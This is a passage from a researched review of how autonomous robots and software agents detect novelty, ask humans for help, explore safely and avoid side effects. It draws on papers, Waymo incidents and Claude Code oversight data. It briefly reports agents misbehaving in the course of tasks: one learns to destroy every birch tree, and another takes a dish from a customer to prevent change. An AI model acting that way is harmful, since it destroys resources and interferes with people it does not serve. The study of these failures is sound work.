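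Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes how glossy the floor is. The mentor has driven over floors with a gloss of 0.2 and 0.4, and the set distance is 0.05. At a gloss of 0.22, if the default learner proposes driving on, the robot does so. At 0.9, it asks the mentor. It also asks at 0.22 if the default learner proposes reversing, because the test covers the proposed action as well as the state, and the mentor has never reversed on a similar floor.

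The proof assumes that knowledge transfers between similar states. If the agent does in one state what the mentor would do in another, the added danger is at most a constant L times the distance between the two states, and the agent doesn't need to know L.

Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's regret against the mentor starting from the same state. They prove that total regret over T steps and the number of queries both grow no faster than T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Because the exponent is below 1, the average regret per step and the share of steps with a query both shrink towards zero as T grows.

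The exponent follows from a short calculation. With n = 1, L = 1 and a million steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm sets the distance to 0.001. The default learner makes about 32 wrong proposals that the agent might follow. Each adds at most 0.001 to the chance of disaster, for a total of at most about 0.032. A disaster loses at most the reward for all million steps, so the expected loss is at most about 31,600.

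The guarantee quickly loses its practical value as the description includes more numbers. The last column of the table shows how many steps pass before the bound on queries falls to one query per hundred steps.

| Numbers describing the state (n) | Bound on regret and on queries over a million steps | Steps before the bound on queries reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
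| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The cause is the number of different situations in which the agent has to ask. Ten points spaced 0.1 apart cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes ten billion. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, each of which adds a dimension. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest starting the agent with recorded data so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

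Plaut and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent needs a perfect measure of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. If varnish and polished tile have the same gloss, the distance between them is zero and the robot drives onto the varnish. They reply, using spots on X-rays as an example, that a good description would distinguish situations that call for different actions. This is a reasonable assumption for a theorem, but it leaves the hardest part of handling novelty to whoever designs the description. They cite an earlier proof that without this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid disaster, even with a fairly simple mentor.

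Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that asks for help by handing control to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. It estimates how much watching for periods of various lengths would change its beliefs about the world and about the mentor's behaviour.

Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. If its chance of handing control to the mentor were above some fixed level infinitely often, it would expect to learn an infinite amount, so the chance must fall to zero. By then Mentee can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's behaviour would bring, so it notices if its own plan would bring less. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and possibly better.

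In a simulated test, the agents moved around a grid of 100 squares with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap could not leave and received a penalty of 30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and each of three agents that explored by themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps.

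Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the whole agent is safe. When Mentee isn't exploring, it follows its own best plan, which may be dangerous if it has generalised badly. Plaut and colleagues' distance test is meant to catch this mistake. Both models assume that the mentor acts in the same step as the request, so neither theorem covers a slow mentor.

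### A thousand cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city's electricity customers, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is the safest choice. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

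Fortune (2025) describes cars stopped in front of intersections with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service and had the cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. According to Cyprus Mail, the service resumed a day later.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the same rule can work in a small power cut and fail in a large one. A fleet has 1,000 cars, and its remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks once every 100 minutes, which makes 10 requests a minute. If a small power cut makes a tenth of the cars ask every 10 minutes, the total rises to 19 a minute, which the workers can still handle.

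In a citywide blackout, all the cars would ask after every 10 minutes of driving, or 100 requests a minute in total. The workers can answer only 40 a minute, so the queue grows until 600 cars are standing still and the 400 still driving send only 40 requests a minute. Each request then takes 600/40, or 15 minutes. In general, the wait is the number of cars divided by the answers per minute, minus the driving time between requests. Doubling the number of workers reduces the wait to 2.5 minutes. If the cars ask half as often instead, it falls to 5 minutes.

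As in Wuhan, a team large enough to handle separate incidents is too small when one cause affects many cars at once. Waiting may also be more dangerous then, because hundreds of cars stopped for 15 minutes at dark intersections can block fire engines, where a single car would only be a nuisance.

However, the cars in a blackout all need the same information, so one answer could serve the whole fleet. Waymo is doing something close to this by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should work well for power cuts, but it does little for the next situation that is new to the whole fleet unless somebody recognises it quickly and sends the cars similar information. A mistake in that information would also reach every car.

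Cyprus Mail quotes two academics who want regulators to set extra requirements for large fleets. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University points out that an earthquake would have been worse, because it might cut the remote workers' own connections while the cars sent even more requests for help.

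### Wrong answers

A quick answer can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes an example in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

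Five other vehicles, all passenger cars, also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the worker made the mistake. The month before, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software after earlier cases of its cars passing school buses. This time the car had acted correctly on its own, and it would have been better for it to wait until the bus left.

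An agent can guard against this by treating an answer as evidence. Suppose a car is 95% sure that it is looking at a school bus with active signals, and its helpers are wrong 2% of the time. After the answer "no", the probability of active signals is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28.

A 28% chance of driving past children who are boarding a bus is far too high, especially when waiting takes only a minute or so. If a second helper also says no, the probability falls to about 0.8%, provided the two helpers' mistakes are independent. Their mistakes may not be independent if both look at the same blurred video.

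The corridor example assumed the caretaker was always right. Asking was worth 7.6 and the detour 6. When he mistakenly calls a slippery floor safe, the robot crosses and falls. If he makes this mistake with more than about 8% of slippery floors, the detour is better.

The formal methods don't protect against the human's mistakes. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the human's help is accurate, and Zhang and colleagues' agent takes the user's permissions as given. Plaut and colleagues don't assume that the mentor is the best possible, but they measure regret against the mentor, so an agent incurs no regret for copying the mentor's mistake.

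### How often software agents ask

People who receive many requests may stop reading them carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. An agent that asks more often can therefore be less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programming assistant takes 200 actions a day. If it asks only about the ten riskiest, which include 90% of the harmful ones, a fresh reviewer who misses 5% of those stops about 86% of all harmful actions. If it asks about all 200, a tired reviewer who misses 40% of the harmful ones stops only 60%.

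The largest set of measurements concerns Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Users can approve its actions one at a time or let it approve them automatically. New users chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, according to a summary of Anthropic's 2026 study on the website of CFA UK, a society for investment professionals.

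This would be expected if people get tired of approving requests, but it isn't direct evidence of fatigue. Experienced users also interrupt the program more often than new ones. According to The Decoder, Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users let the program work and step in when something goes wrong. The study doesn't seem to have measured how many harmful actions users approve by mistake, which one would need to know to choose between the two explanations.

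The Decoder also reports that in other software built on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covers 87% of tool calls (commands the models send to other programs) on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code. On complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, it covers 67%. Oversight is thus less common where mistakes are harder to spot, perhaps because complex tasks involve too many steps for anyone to check.

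Claude Code makes up for some of this by asking users for clarification. On the most complex goals, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. It asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. The figures come from 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a copy of the study's captions on MarketNews.

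According to Darwin AI, another software company, 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. Most of these questions seem to be about what the user wants. Only the diagnostic ones clearly resemble a robot's question about a strange floor, so the study provides little evidence of how the program responds to novelty.

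The rates also don't show whether Claude Code asks at the right moments. When it should have asked but went ahead, the data include the case only if the user noticed and interrupted. Darwin AI reports that 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context, some of which Claude Code could presumably have asked for.

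## Damage done by exploration, and ways to limit it

The delivery robot's wheel test takes time and battery power, may tip the robot over, and leaves a mark if the dark patch is fresh varnish. A precaution against one of these harms may do nothing about the others. Moving slowly, for example, makes a fall less likely but doesn't protect the varnish.

### How a test does harm

Every test uses up some resource, and in robot learning the scarce one is often a person's time, because somebody has to put things back after a failed attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues point out in *Leave no Trace* (2017) that a robot collects no data while it waits. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot practises pushing a puck, and if it knocks the puck out of reach, it can't practise again until someone brings the puck back.

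Other changes are permanent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated room in which a box blocks the agent's way. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, it can't get the box out again. An agent that tries each direction once to learn how the box moves may do this on its first attempt.

Tests can also damage the robot. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) uses as its test case a simulated Mars rover that may break if it tries to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees. Straining motors and spinning wheels cause wear that builds up more slowly. Wear can also spoil later experiments, because a robot with worn wheels grips less well than its model predicts.

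An agent may overlook the harm its actions do to others if those actions leave its own abilities unchanged. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still use it later but shorter agents can't.

Finally, a test may have effects that the agent cannot represent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. The robot's model contains nothing about what boxes do to rugs, so it records a successful push, and each further push makes it more confident that pushing is harmless. The robot arm that Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested in 2025 had a similar problem with heat, which its ordinary colour images did not show.

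### Exploring only where return is likely

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) limits exploration by requiring that the agent remain able to return to a home state. The designers choose this state and a safety level δ, such as 0.9. The agent may follow an exploration policy only if, when someone recalls it at a random moment, it can still get home with probability at least δ. Among the policies that meet this condition, it chooses the one from which it expects to learn the most.

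The probability of getting home has to account for what the agent doesn't know. Suppose the delivery robot could enter a storeroom whose door locks behind it. The storeroom has two other doors, one leading out and the other to a stairwell where the robot would be stuck. There is always a way out, but the robot doesn't know which door it is, so its chance of getting home is 50%. At a safety level of 0.9, it has to stay out of the storeroom.

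The rule also can't be a fixed list of safe actions, because repeating an action adds risk. Suppose each wheel test has an independent 2% chance of toppling the robot. The chance that it is still upright is 90.4% after five tests and 88.6% after six, so if the rule requires at least 90%, it allows only five tests.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their algorithm therefore checks a stricter condition. It first computes the best way home from every state, subtracting a margin wherever the agent is unsure how the world will respond. It then looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps the resulting value above δ. Any policy it accepts is safe under the agent's beliefs, but it also rejects some safe ones. In one small example, it overestimates the probability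 of failure by a factor of two.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated rover exploring an area of Mars 2 km long and 1 km wide for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get into places that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much each run reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

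| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No safety rule | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the rule to its average expectation of the terrain, ignoring its uncertainty, did just as badly even when the rule required a 98% chance of getting home. In this experiment, more caution went with more learning, up to a point. The rover that learned most was allowed a 30% chance of never getting home, which would be hard to justify for a real rover.

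This method deals well with uncertainty that the designers have anticipated. The rover didn't know the exact height of the ground, but it knew how steep a slope it could climb. Suppose the soil is looser than expected and the real limit is 3 degrees. The rover drives down a 4-degree slope because it calculates that it can climb back, and it gets stuck at the bottom. Its calculated chance of getting home may have been 0.98 throughout. When an agent encounters something novel, its return may depend on the part of its model that has just failed.

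### Growing a safe area

Another approach starts from places that are known to be safe and extends the safe area a little at a time. Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, measures some safety-related quantity, such as grip or slope, and assumes that it changes smoothly from one place to the next. The algorithm classifies a new place s as safe if it can find a place s′ in the current safe area for which

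l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h.

Here l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the quantity at s′, d is the distance between the two places, L is the most the quantity can change per unit of distance, and h is the lowest safe value.

Suppose the delivery robot needs a grip of at least 0.3, and grip can change by at most 0.2 per metre. At the edge of the dark patch, the robot's cautious estimate of grip is 0.7. Even if grip falls as fast as it can, it will be at least 0.3 for the next 2 metres. The robot rolls 1 metre onto the patch and measures again. If its cautious estimate there is 0.6, the safe area extends to 2.5 metres from the edge. If the estimate is 0.35, the safe area doesn't grow, and the robot has good reason to turn back.

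The robot must also be able to reach the new place and return from it without leaving the safe area. SafeMDP considers the places that pass these tests and where a good reading could extend the safe area, and visits the one where its estimate is most uncertain. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers can set as close to 1 as they like, the agent never enters an unsafe place and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy.

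SafeMDP guided a simulated rover through an area of 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement. A rover that chose its moves at random soon attempted an unsafe one. Another checked for steepness but not for a way back, and got stuck. A third checked for a way back but not for steepness, and drove over the edge of the crater.

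The experiment doesn't quite test the theorem. The margins the proof requires would have made the rover very cautious, so Turchetta and colleagues used a smaller, fixed margin, meant to keep the rover safe at each step instead of over the whole run. They also classified places directly from a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the terrain, and used the smoothness limit L only to decide which measurements might extend the safe area.

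Both Mars experiments use terrain from the same part of the planet and are based on the same vehicle, NASA's Mars Science Laboratory. Moldovan and Abbeel set the rover's climbing limit at 5 degrees because it would slip on anything steeper. Turchetta and colleagues use 30 degrees, lowered to 25 for safety. A rover that drove down a 20-degree slope could therefore climb back up it only in the second experiment. Both algorithms take the effects of driving as given, so neither could have discovered which limit was right without trying to climb.

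Smoothness is the assumption most likely to fail after novelty. Where dry tiles meet spilt water, grip can drop from 0.7 to 0.1 within a centimetre, and an agent that assumes a limit of 0.2 per metre would not predict this. Turchetta and colleagues consider it impossible to guarantee safety without prior knowledge if the safety measure can jump. Designers could raise L to allow for such jumps, but then the agent could hardly expand the area it considers safe.

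Old measurements can also become wrong. In the version of SafeMDP with the proof, the safe area never shrinks, because each new measurement can only narrow the earlier estimates. That makes sense if the world stays the same, but if someone spills water on tiles that the robot measured yesterday, those tiles remain in the safe area. After a novelty flag, the agent would have to discard at least some of its old measurements, and it may not know which.

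### Practising the way back

An agent that can't calculate a way back to its starting state may be able to learn one. In Eysenbach and colleagues' method, the agent learns a forward policy that attempts the task and, at the same time, a reset policy that tries to return everything to the starting state. By practising resets, the agent also learns to estimate how likely the reset policy is to succeed after each action. It checks this estimate before taking any action the forward policy proposes. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent aborts the attempt and switches to the reset policy.

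Estimates of the chance of a successful reset may be wrong in unfamiliar states, so the agent trains several networks with different random starting values. Suppose three networks give estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.4. A pessimistic agent aborts because one estimate is below the threshold. An agent that uses the average, 0.57, continues, and so does an optimistic agent, which aborts only if all three estimates are below the threshold. Eysenbach and colleagues expect pessimism to prevent more accidents but to leave the agent with less experience.

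In a small simulated grid with squares that the agent couldn't leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of outside resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. In the puck task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but reached the same reward with half as many outside resets. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many outside resets as with ordinary training and performed better in the end, apparently because it spent less time at the bottom of the cliff.

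All these results come from simulations, where an outside reset is trivial. Even the improved agents reached states they couldn't leave, particularly early in training when the reset policy was poor. An agent concludes that it is stuck only after a set number of failed attempts to return, which is too late to prevent damage if a real robot has fallen off a cliff or slipped while carrying a parcel.

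A novel situation partly returns the agent to this early period. A robot that has practised reversing on dry tiles will predict with high confidence that it can reverse, even on a wet floor that looks the same. Training several networks doesn't necessarily help, because all of them learned from dry tiles. Their predictions may agree and still be wrong, as in Cao and Bansal's simulated slippery zone.

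Another weakness is that the method can restore only the parts of the world that the reset reward measures. In Eysenbach and colleagues' walking and running tasks, the reset policy earns a high reward when the robot is standing upright. For the delivery robot, a successful reset might mean being back on the tiles with the parcel on board, even if it has left wheel tracks all over the varnish.

### Penalising lost options

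Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions close off future possibilities. At each step, the agent receives

r − β × d,

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the agent has changed the world compared with some baseline, and β determines how much the change matters. Unlike a strict ban on irreversible actions, this lets an agent break eggs for an omelette while still discouraging it from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

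A simple choice for d is how hard it has become to return to the baseline state. This measure fails in the room with the box. The agent must move the box to get past, and whichever way it pushes, it can't put the box back and still be on the far side. A harmless push to the right gets the same penalty as a push into the corner, so the agent takes the shorter route, which puts the box in the corner. Similarly, an agent that has to break one vase would get no further penalty for breaking the other 99.

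Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, a measure that penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach. For every possible state, it compares how easily the agent could reach that state from the baseline and from its actual position. It then averages the losses over all states, counting any gains as zero. Suppose there are ten possible states, all reachable from the baseline. Pushing the box to the right puts two of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.2, while pushing it into the corner puts six out of reach, for a penalty of 0.6. If the penalty is multiplied by a β of 5 and the shortcut through the corner saves a step worth 1, the corner push adds 2 to the weighted penalty and saves only 1, so the agent pushes the box to the right.

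The baseline also affects what the agent does. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

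Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step, and then predict what would follow in each case if the agent did nothing more. In their small simulated worlds, this baseline combined with relative reachability avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour. However, the penalty counts each change only once. If a test has spilt something, the spill becomes part of the next baseline, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to clean it up.

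To use this measure, the agent needs correct dynamics to calculate which states it can still reach, and a description of the world that includes the important losses. If its model represents a glossy floor as dry, driving onto it appears to make no states unreachable. If the model leaves out the varnish, the agent can calculate that it can reach the same states before and after leaving tracks. Saisubramanian and colleagues found some evidence of the first problem in their experiments. Their adaptation of the method did poorly with a learned model of side effects and much better with a perfect one, though it differed considerably from the original.

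### Harm to others

An agent that preserves its own options can still take options away from others, as with the object on the high shelf. Klassen and colleagues therefore have the planner consider what other agents may want to do afterwards. In their example of the truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean the oil from up to three squares.

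| What the planner minimises | Unrequested changes to facts | Animal goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the effort of reaching the factory | 17 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| The number of changes | 13 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| The number of blocked goals | Not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

When the planner minimises the number of changes, the truck cleans up some oil, but not where it would help the animals. When the planner considers the animals' goals, the truck cleans squares that reopen the way to the tree and the fountain, and only the wood remains out of reach. The raccoon may still have to take a different route from its planned one, so Klassen and colleagues also define a version that protects the other agents' existing plans.

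The planner needs a list of goals that others might have, which it can weight by probability. It also assumes that the others act only after the truck has finished. People in an office don't wait for a robot to finish, so a robot testing the floor at nine in the morning may get in the way of people already walking across it.

This example assumes that the model has a fact for oil on each square and predicts that driving leaves oil behind. If the leak is new, the model still has those facts but predicts that driving leaves the squares clean, so the planner sends the truck straight to the factory. A rich description of the world doesn't prevent the first spill, but it lets the truck record the spill, if its sensors cover the ground behind it, and then correct its prediction and plan how to use its three cleaning actions.

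In their paper on learned planning models, Klassen and colleagues suggest that programs that monitor a plan should track its side effects as well as whether the goal is still achievable. This would be particularly useful during experiments, because an agent that checks only the result it is testing for will miss most of its other effects.

### Learning which changes people mind

Even an agent that can observe a change may not know that anyone objects to it. Saisubramanian and colleagues studied how an agent can learn this from people or from its own exploration. They assume the agent's model is good enough for the task but contains nothing about harmful side effects. The agent collects examples of actions with the penalty for each, trains a program to predict the penalty for other actions, and then plans again.

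The task keeps priority, but the user allows the agent some slack, the largest loss in task performance it may accept to avoid harm. In one of the two simulated domains, a car's task score rises by 1 for each square it crosses at high speed and by 2 at low speed, and lower scores are better. Speeding through a puddle splashes water, which carries a separate penalty of 10 if pedestrians are nearby and 5 otherwise. On a route of 20 squares with three puddles, the car scores 20 if it drives fast throughout and 23 if it slows down for the puddles. It therefore needs a slack of 3, or 15%, to avoid splashing altogether. In the actual experiments, the slack needed was typically within 15% too.

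In the other domain, a robot pushes a box across a 15-by-15 grid, and the box damages the surface of some squares. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways of teaching the agent.

| Source of information | What the agent learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | The exact penalty for a randomly chosen action | Large reduction in harm with 500 questions |
| Strict approval | Whether a randomly chosen action does any harm | Large reduction with 500 questions, but no distinction between mild and severe harm |
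| Lenient approval | Whether a randomly chosen action does severe harm | Mild harm continues |
| Corrections | A person stops the agent and names a better action | Needs few examples, but someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | Differences between a person's route and the agent's own | Doesn't always reduce harm, even with more demonstrations |
| Exploration | The penalty after trying an action | Learns to reduce harm in a reasonable number of attempts |

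The exploring agent tried a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 at each step and otherwise followed its usual plan. The three rates gave largely similar results because the agent mostly stayed near its usual route. Exploring near that route was enough here because the harm the agent needed to know about was also nearby. It might not be enough after a change that forces the agent onto a different route.

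These conditions were favourable for exploration because the simulator returned a penalty immediately after each harmful action, whereas a real robot receives no such signal when its wheel marks a floor. Designers had to program the penalties beforehand, so the agent could discover where a known kind of harm occurred, but not a kind they had overlooked.

Human feedback and exploration both gave worse results when Saisubramanian and colleagues removed relevant facts from the agent's description of the world. In the driving domain, they removed puddles and pedestrians and left only the car's speed. The car then received a penalty for driving fast in some places but not in others, and it couldn't tell those places apart. More examples can't solve this problem, because they only improve the car's estimate of the average penalty for driving fast.

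A person can sometimes get around it by changing the environment instead of teaching the agent. In a second set of experiments, the agent showed sample routes to a simulated helper, who could move a vase, remove the rug or cover it with a protective sheet. After seeing at most five routes, the helper found a change, from 24 options, that prevented the harm. The agent kept the same plan and never had to learn what a rug was. Similarly, the caretaker could lay a mat over the varnish if he knows about the varnish and gets there before the robot.

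### When one mistake is too many

Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to harm that is undesirable but not catastrophic, and several of its features would be dangerous otherwise. The method puts the task ahead of avoiding harm, and they acknowledge that this may have to change. If the car in the puddle example has a slack of only 2, it slows down for two puddles and splashes through the third. That may be acceptable with water, but a car that might hit someone should arrive late or not at all. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that an agent using the method Zhang, Durfee and Singh published in 2020 stops if it can't avoid side effects. They consider this unsuitable for minor harm, but it seems right for catastrophic harm.

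Exploration is the bigger problem because an agent that learns about a penalty by incurring it has to do the harm at least once. Suppose that in each attempt the robot passes through one state where one of its four actions is fatal. If it chooses at random among the four with probability 0.1, the lowest of the three exploration rates, it takes the fatal action in 2.5% of attempts. Its chance of surviving 100 attempts is then about 8%.

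A few successful tests don't rule out such an outcome either. The 2022 method assumes that a harmful action causes damage every time, but Saisubramanian and colleagues' earlier survey also includes side effects that occur only with some probability. If an action does damage one time in five, three tests in a row will show no damage 51% of the time.

When an action could cause catastrophic harm, the agent therefore has to learn about it without taking it in the real environment. It can ask a person to judge the action beforehand, which works only if the person recognises the danger. It can also practise in a simulator, as Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend for self-driving cars. But a simulator built before the novelty appeared is missing the same information as the agent's model, so the delivery robot could not use it to find out whether the dark patch is slippery.

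## Choosing among the responses in a running system

A running agent needs a rule for choosing a response when it detects novelty. Designers can put this rule in a separate component, called a selector, which uses a few facts about the situation to start one of the four responses.

### What the selector needs to know

The right response depends on whether the novelty blocks the task, because an agent with a working plan can consider carrying on. It also depends on whether anyone could reverse the agent's next actions, since an irreversible experiment requires much more evidence beforehand. The time left, which may be hours for a parked robot but is minutes for a hovering drone, limits how long the agent can wait or ask. Asking also depends on whether a competent person is free to answer. Finally, the choice depends on how often novelty flags of this kind are correct.

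The agent should choose both a response and a condition for ending it. The instruction "halt" is incomplete without such a condition, which could be added as follows: "Halt until the camera sees tiles again, and ask the caretaker after one minute if it doesn't." The condition can be an observation or an answer, but every response, like every query, also needs a time limit.

Some of these inputs come from the model that has just failed, so its prediction that the robot can undo a wheel test may be wrong. A cautious selector would treat an action as irreversible if the prediction that it can be undone concerns the detected novelty.

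### Carrying on unless the task is blocked

The agent that Goel and colleagues built briefly examines anything new, then returns to its task. If it can't find a plan or an action fails, it works through a series of repairs, the last of which is learning by trial and error.

This rule works well when the novelty turns out not to matter. In one test, a rival character started mining diamonds first, which could have left none for the agent. The basic version of the agent didn't notice, but it usually succeeded because its own plan also happened to start with diamonds.

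An evaluation team tested the agent on 288 novelties, some of which they had kept secret from the developers. The basic version, which reasons with explicit facts and rules, completed 64.4% of the games that contained a novelty. A version that added trial-and-error learning as a last resort completed 66.6%. A version that also had a learned model of the other characters' behaviour was the best at detecting novelty but completed only 61.9%. Goel and colleagues suspect that the agent's experiments changed how the other characters behaved, and that the model then flagged this behaviour as novel, so the agent spent more time investigating. Each version ran only once, so the differences may partly be chance, but the same thing could plausibly happen to any agent that experiments around others.

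The rule doesn't account for whether an action can be undone. When a new kind of birch tree yielded no rubber, the learning component learned to break every birch in the game. This left the planner with only oaks, which still yielded rubber. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that if actions are irreversible and the world doesn't restart, the learner may destroy every remaining way of completing the task.

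### Describing the novelty before responding

A selector can also choose a response based on what the novelty seems to be. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose that an agent describe each novelty using what it already knows and choose the response that matches the description. Their example is a robot that greets hotel guests. If an unfamiliar object is a person with luggage, the robot asks for the person's name. If it is a person without luggage, the robot does nothing, and if it moves but isn't a person, the robot tells the staff.

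If the agent can't describe the novelty, it takes a default response. The hotel robot does nothing or reports to the staff, and a self-driving car slows down as soon as possible. The agent should also assess the risk of each decision and learn from mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe a car that slips on a shiny black surface after driving safely over many others. It might then slow down for all of them.

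They also describe a working dialogue system that follows this scheme. When it doesn't understand a command, it identifies the difficult part and offers the user a few likely meanings. If it isn't confident which part is difficult, it asks the user to rephrase. It also limits its questions so as not to annoy people. The paper doesn't report how well this works. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (Mazumder and Liu, 2024) presents a later version of the framework, called SOLA.

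The default protects the agent only when it recognises that its description of the situation has failed. The Cruise taxi wrongly classified its collision as a side impact and acted on that classification. Slowing down is also a low-risk default only in some places, and Wuhan's ring road, where cars stopped, was not one of them.

### Asking within a budget

When human attention is scarce, the selector can work within a budget for it. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents such a rule for robots that learn by imitating a human supervisor. The robot hands control to the supervisor when its situation is either novel or risky. It measures novelty much as UNISafe does, by how much several separately trained copies of its control program disagree. It calculates risk as 1 minus its estimated chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less.

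The robot needs to measure both novelty and risk. Threading a ring over a peg can go wrong even when it is familiar, so measuring novelty alone would miss that risk. The risk estimate is reliable only near the situations in its training data, so the robot asks about a novel situation regardless of the estimated risk.

The user sets the budget as a share of time steps, for example 1%. The robot then sets each threshold so that only 1% of the situations it has visited exceed it. The condition for taking back control is stricter, since the robot's estimated risk must be below the median of past situations and the action it would take must be close to the supervisor's.

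After training on the peg task in simulation, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 after training in which the supervisor decided when to step in. Without either the novelty or the risk measure, it succeeded in 49. With help available, the full version succeeded in all 20 attempts.

Hoque and colleagues measure the supervisor's burden in a task as

C × (L + I),

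where C is the number of handovers to the human, L is the time lost in switching control back and forth, and I is the number of actions the human takes each time. In training, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 handovers and 43.6 human actions per successful attempt. SafeDAgger, an older method, needed 3.89 handovers but only 19.8 actions. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less of a burden if each handover loses more than about eight time steps. For someone who has to stop other work and understand what the robot is doing, that seems likely.

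In one study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods, and the participants found more pairs of cards.

The budget is only an estimate based on past situations. If new lighting made every camera image unfamiliar, nearly every situation could exceed the novelty threshold, and the robot would ask almost constantly. The selector therefore needs another response to use once its budget runs out. The risk measure also covers only task failure, so it leaves out side effects such as tracks in varnish.

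### Keeping the options open while deciding

A careful decision may take longer than a moving machine can wait. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with AESOP, which combines a fast detector with a slower reasoner. The detector uses a small language model to turn a description of the scene into a list of numbers, and flags the scene if the list is unlike any recorded during earlier uneventful operation. A large language model then decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use.

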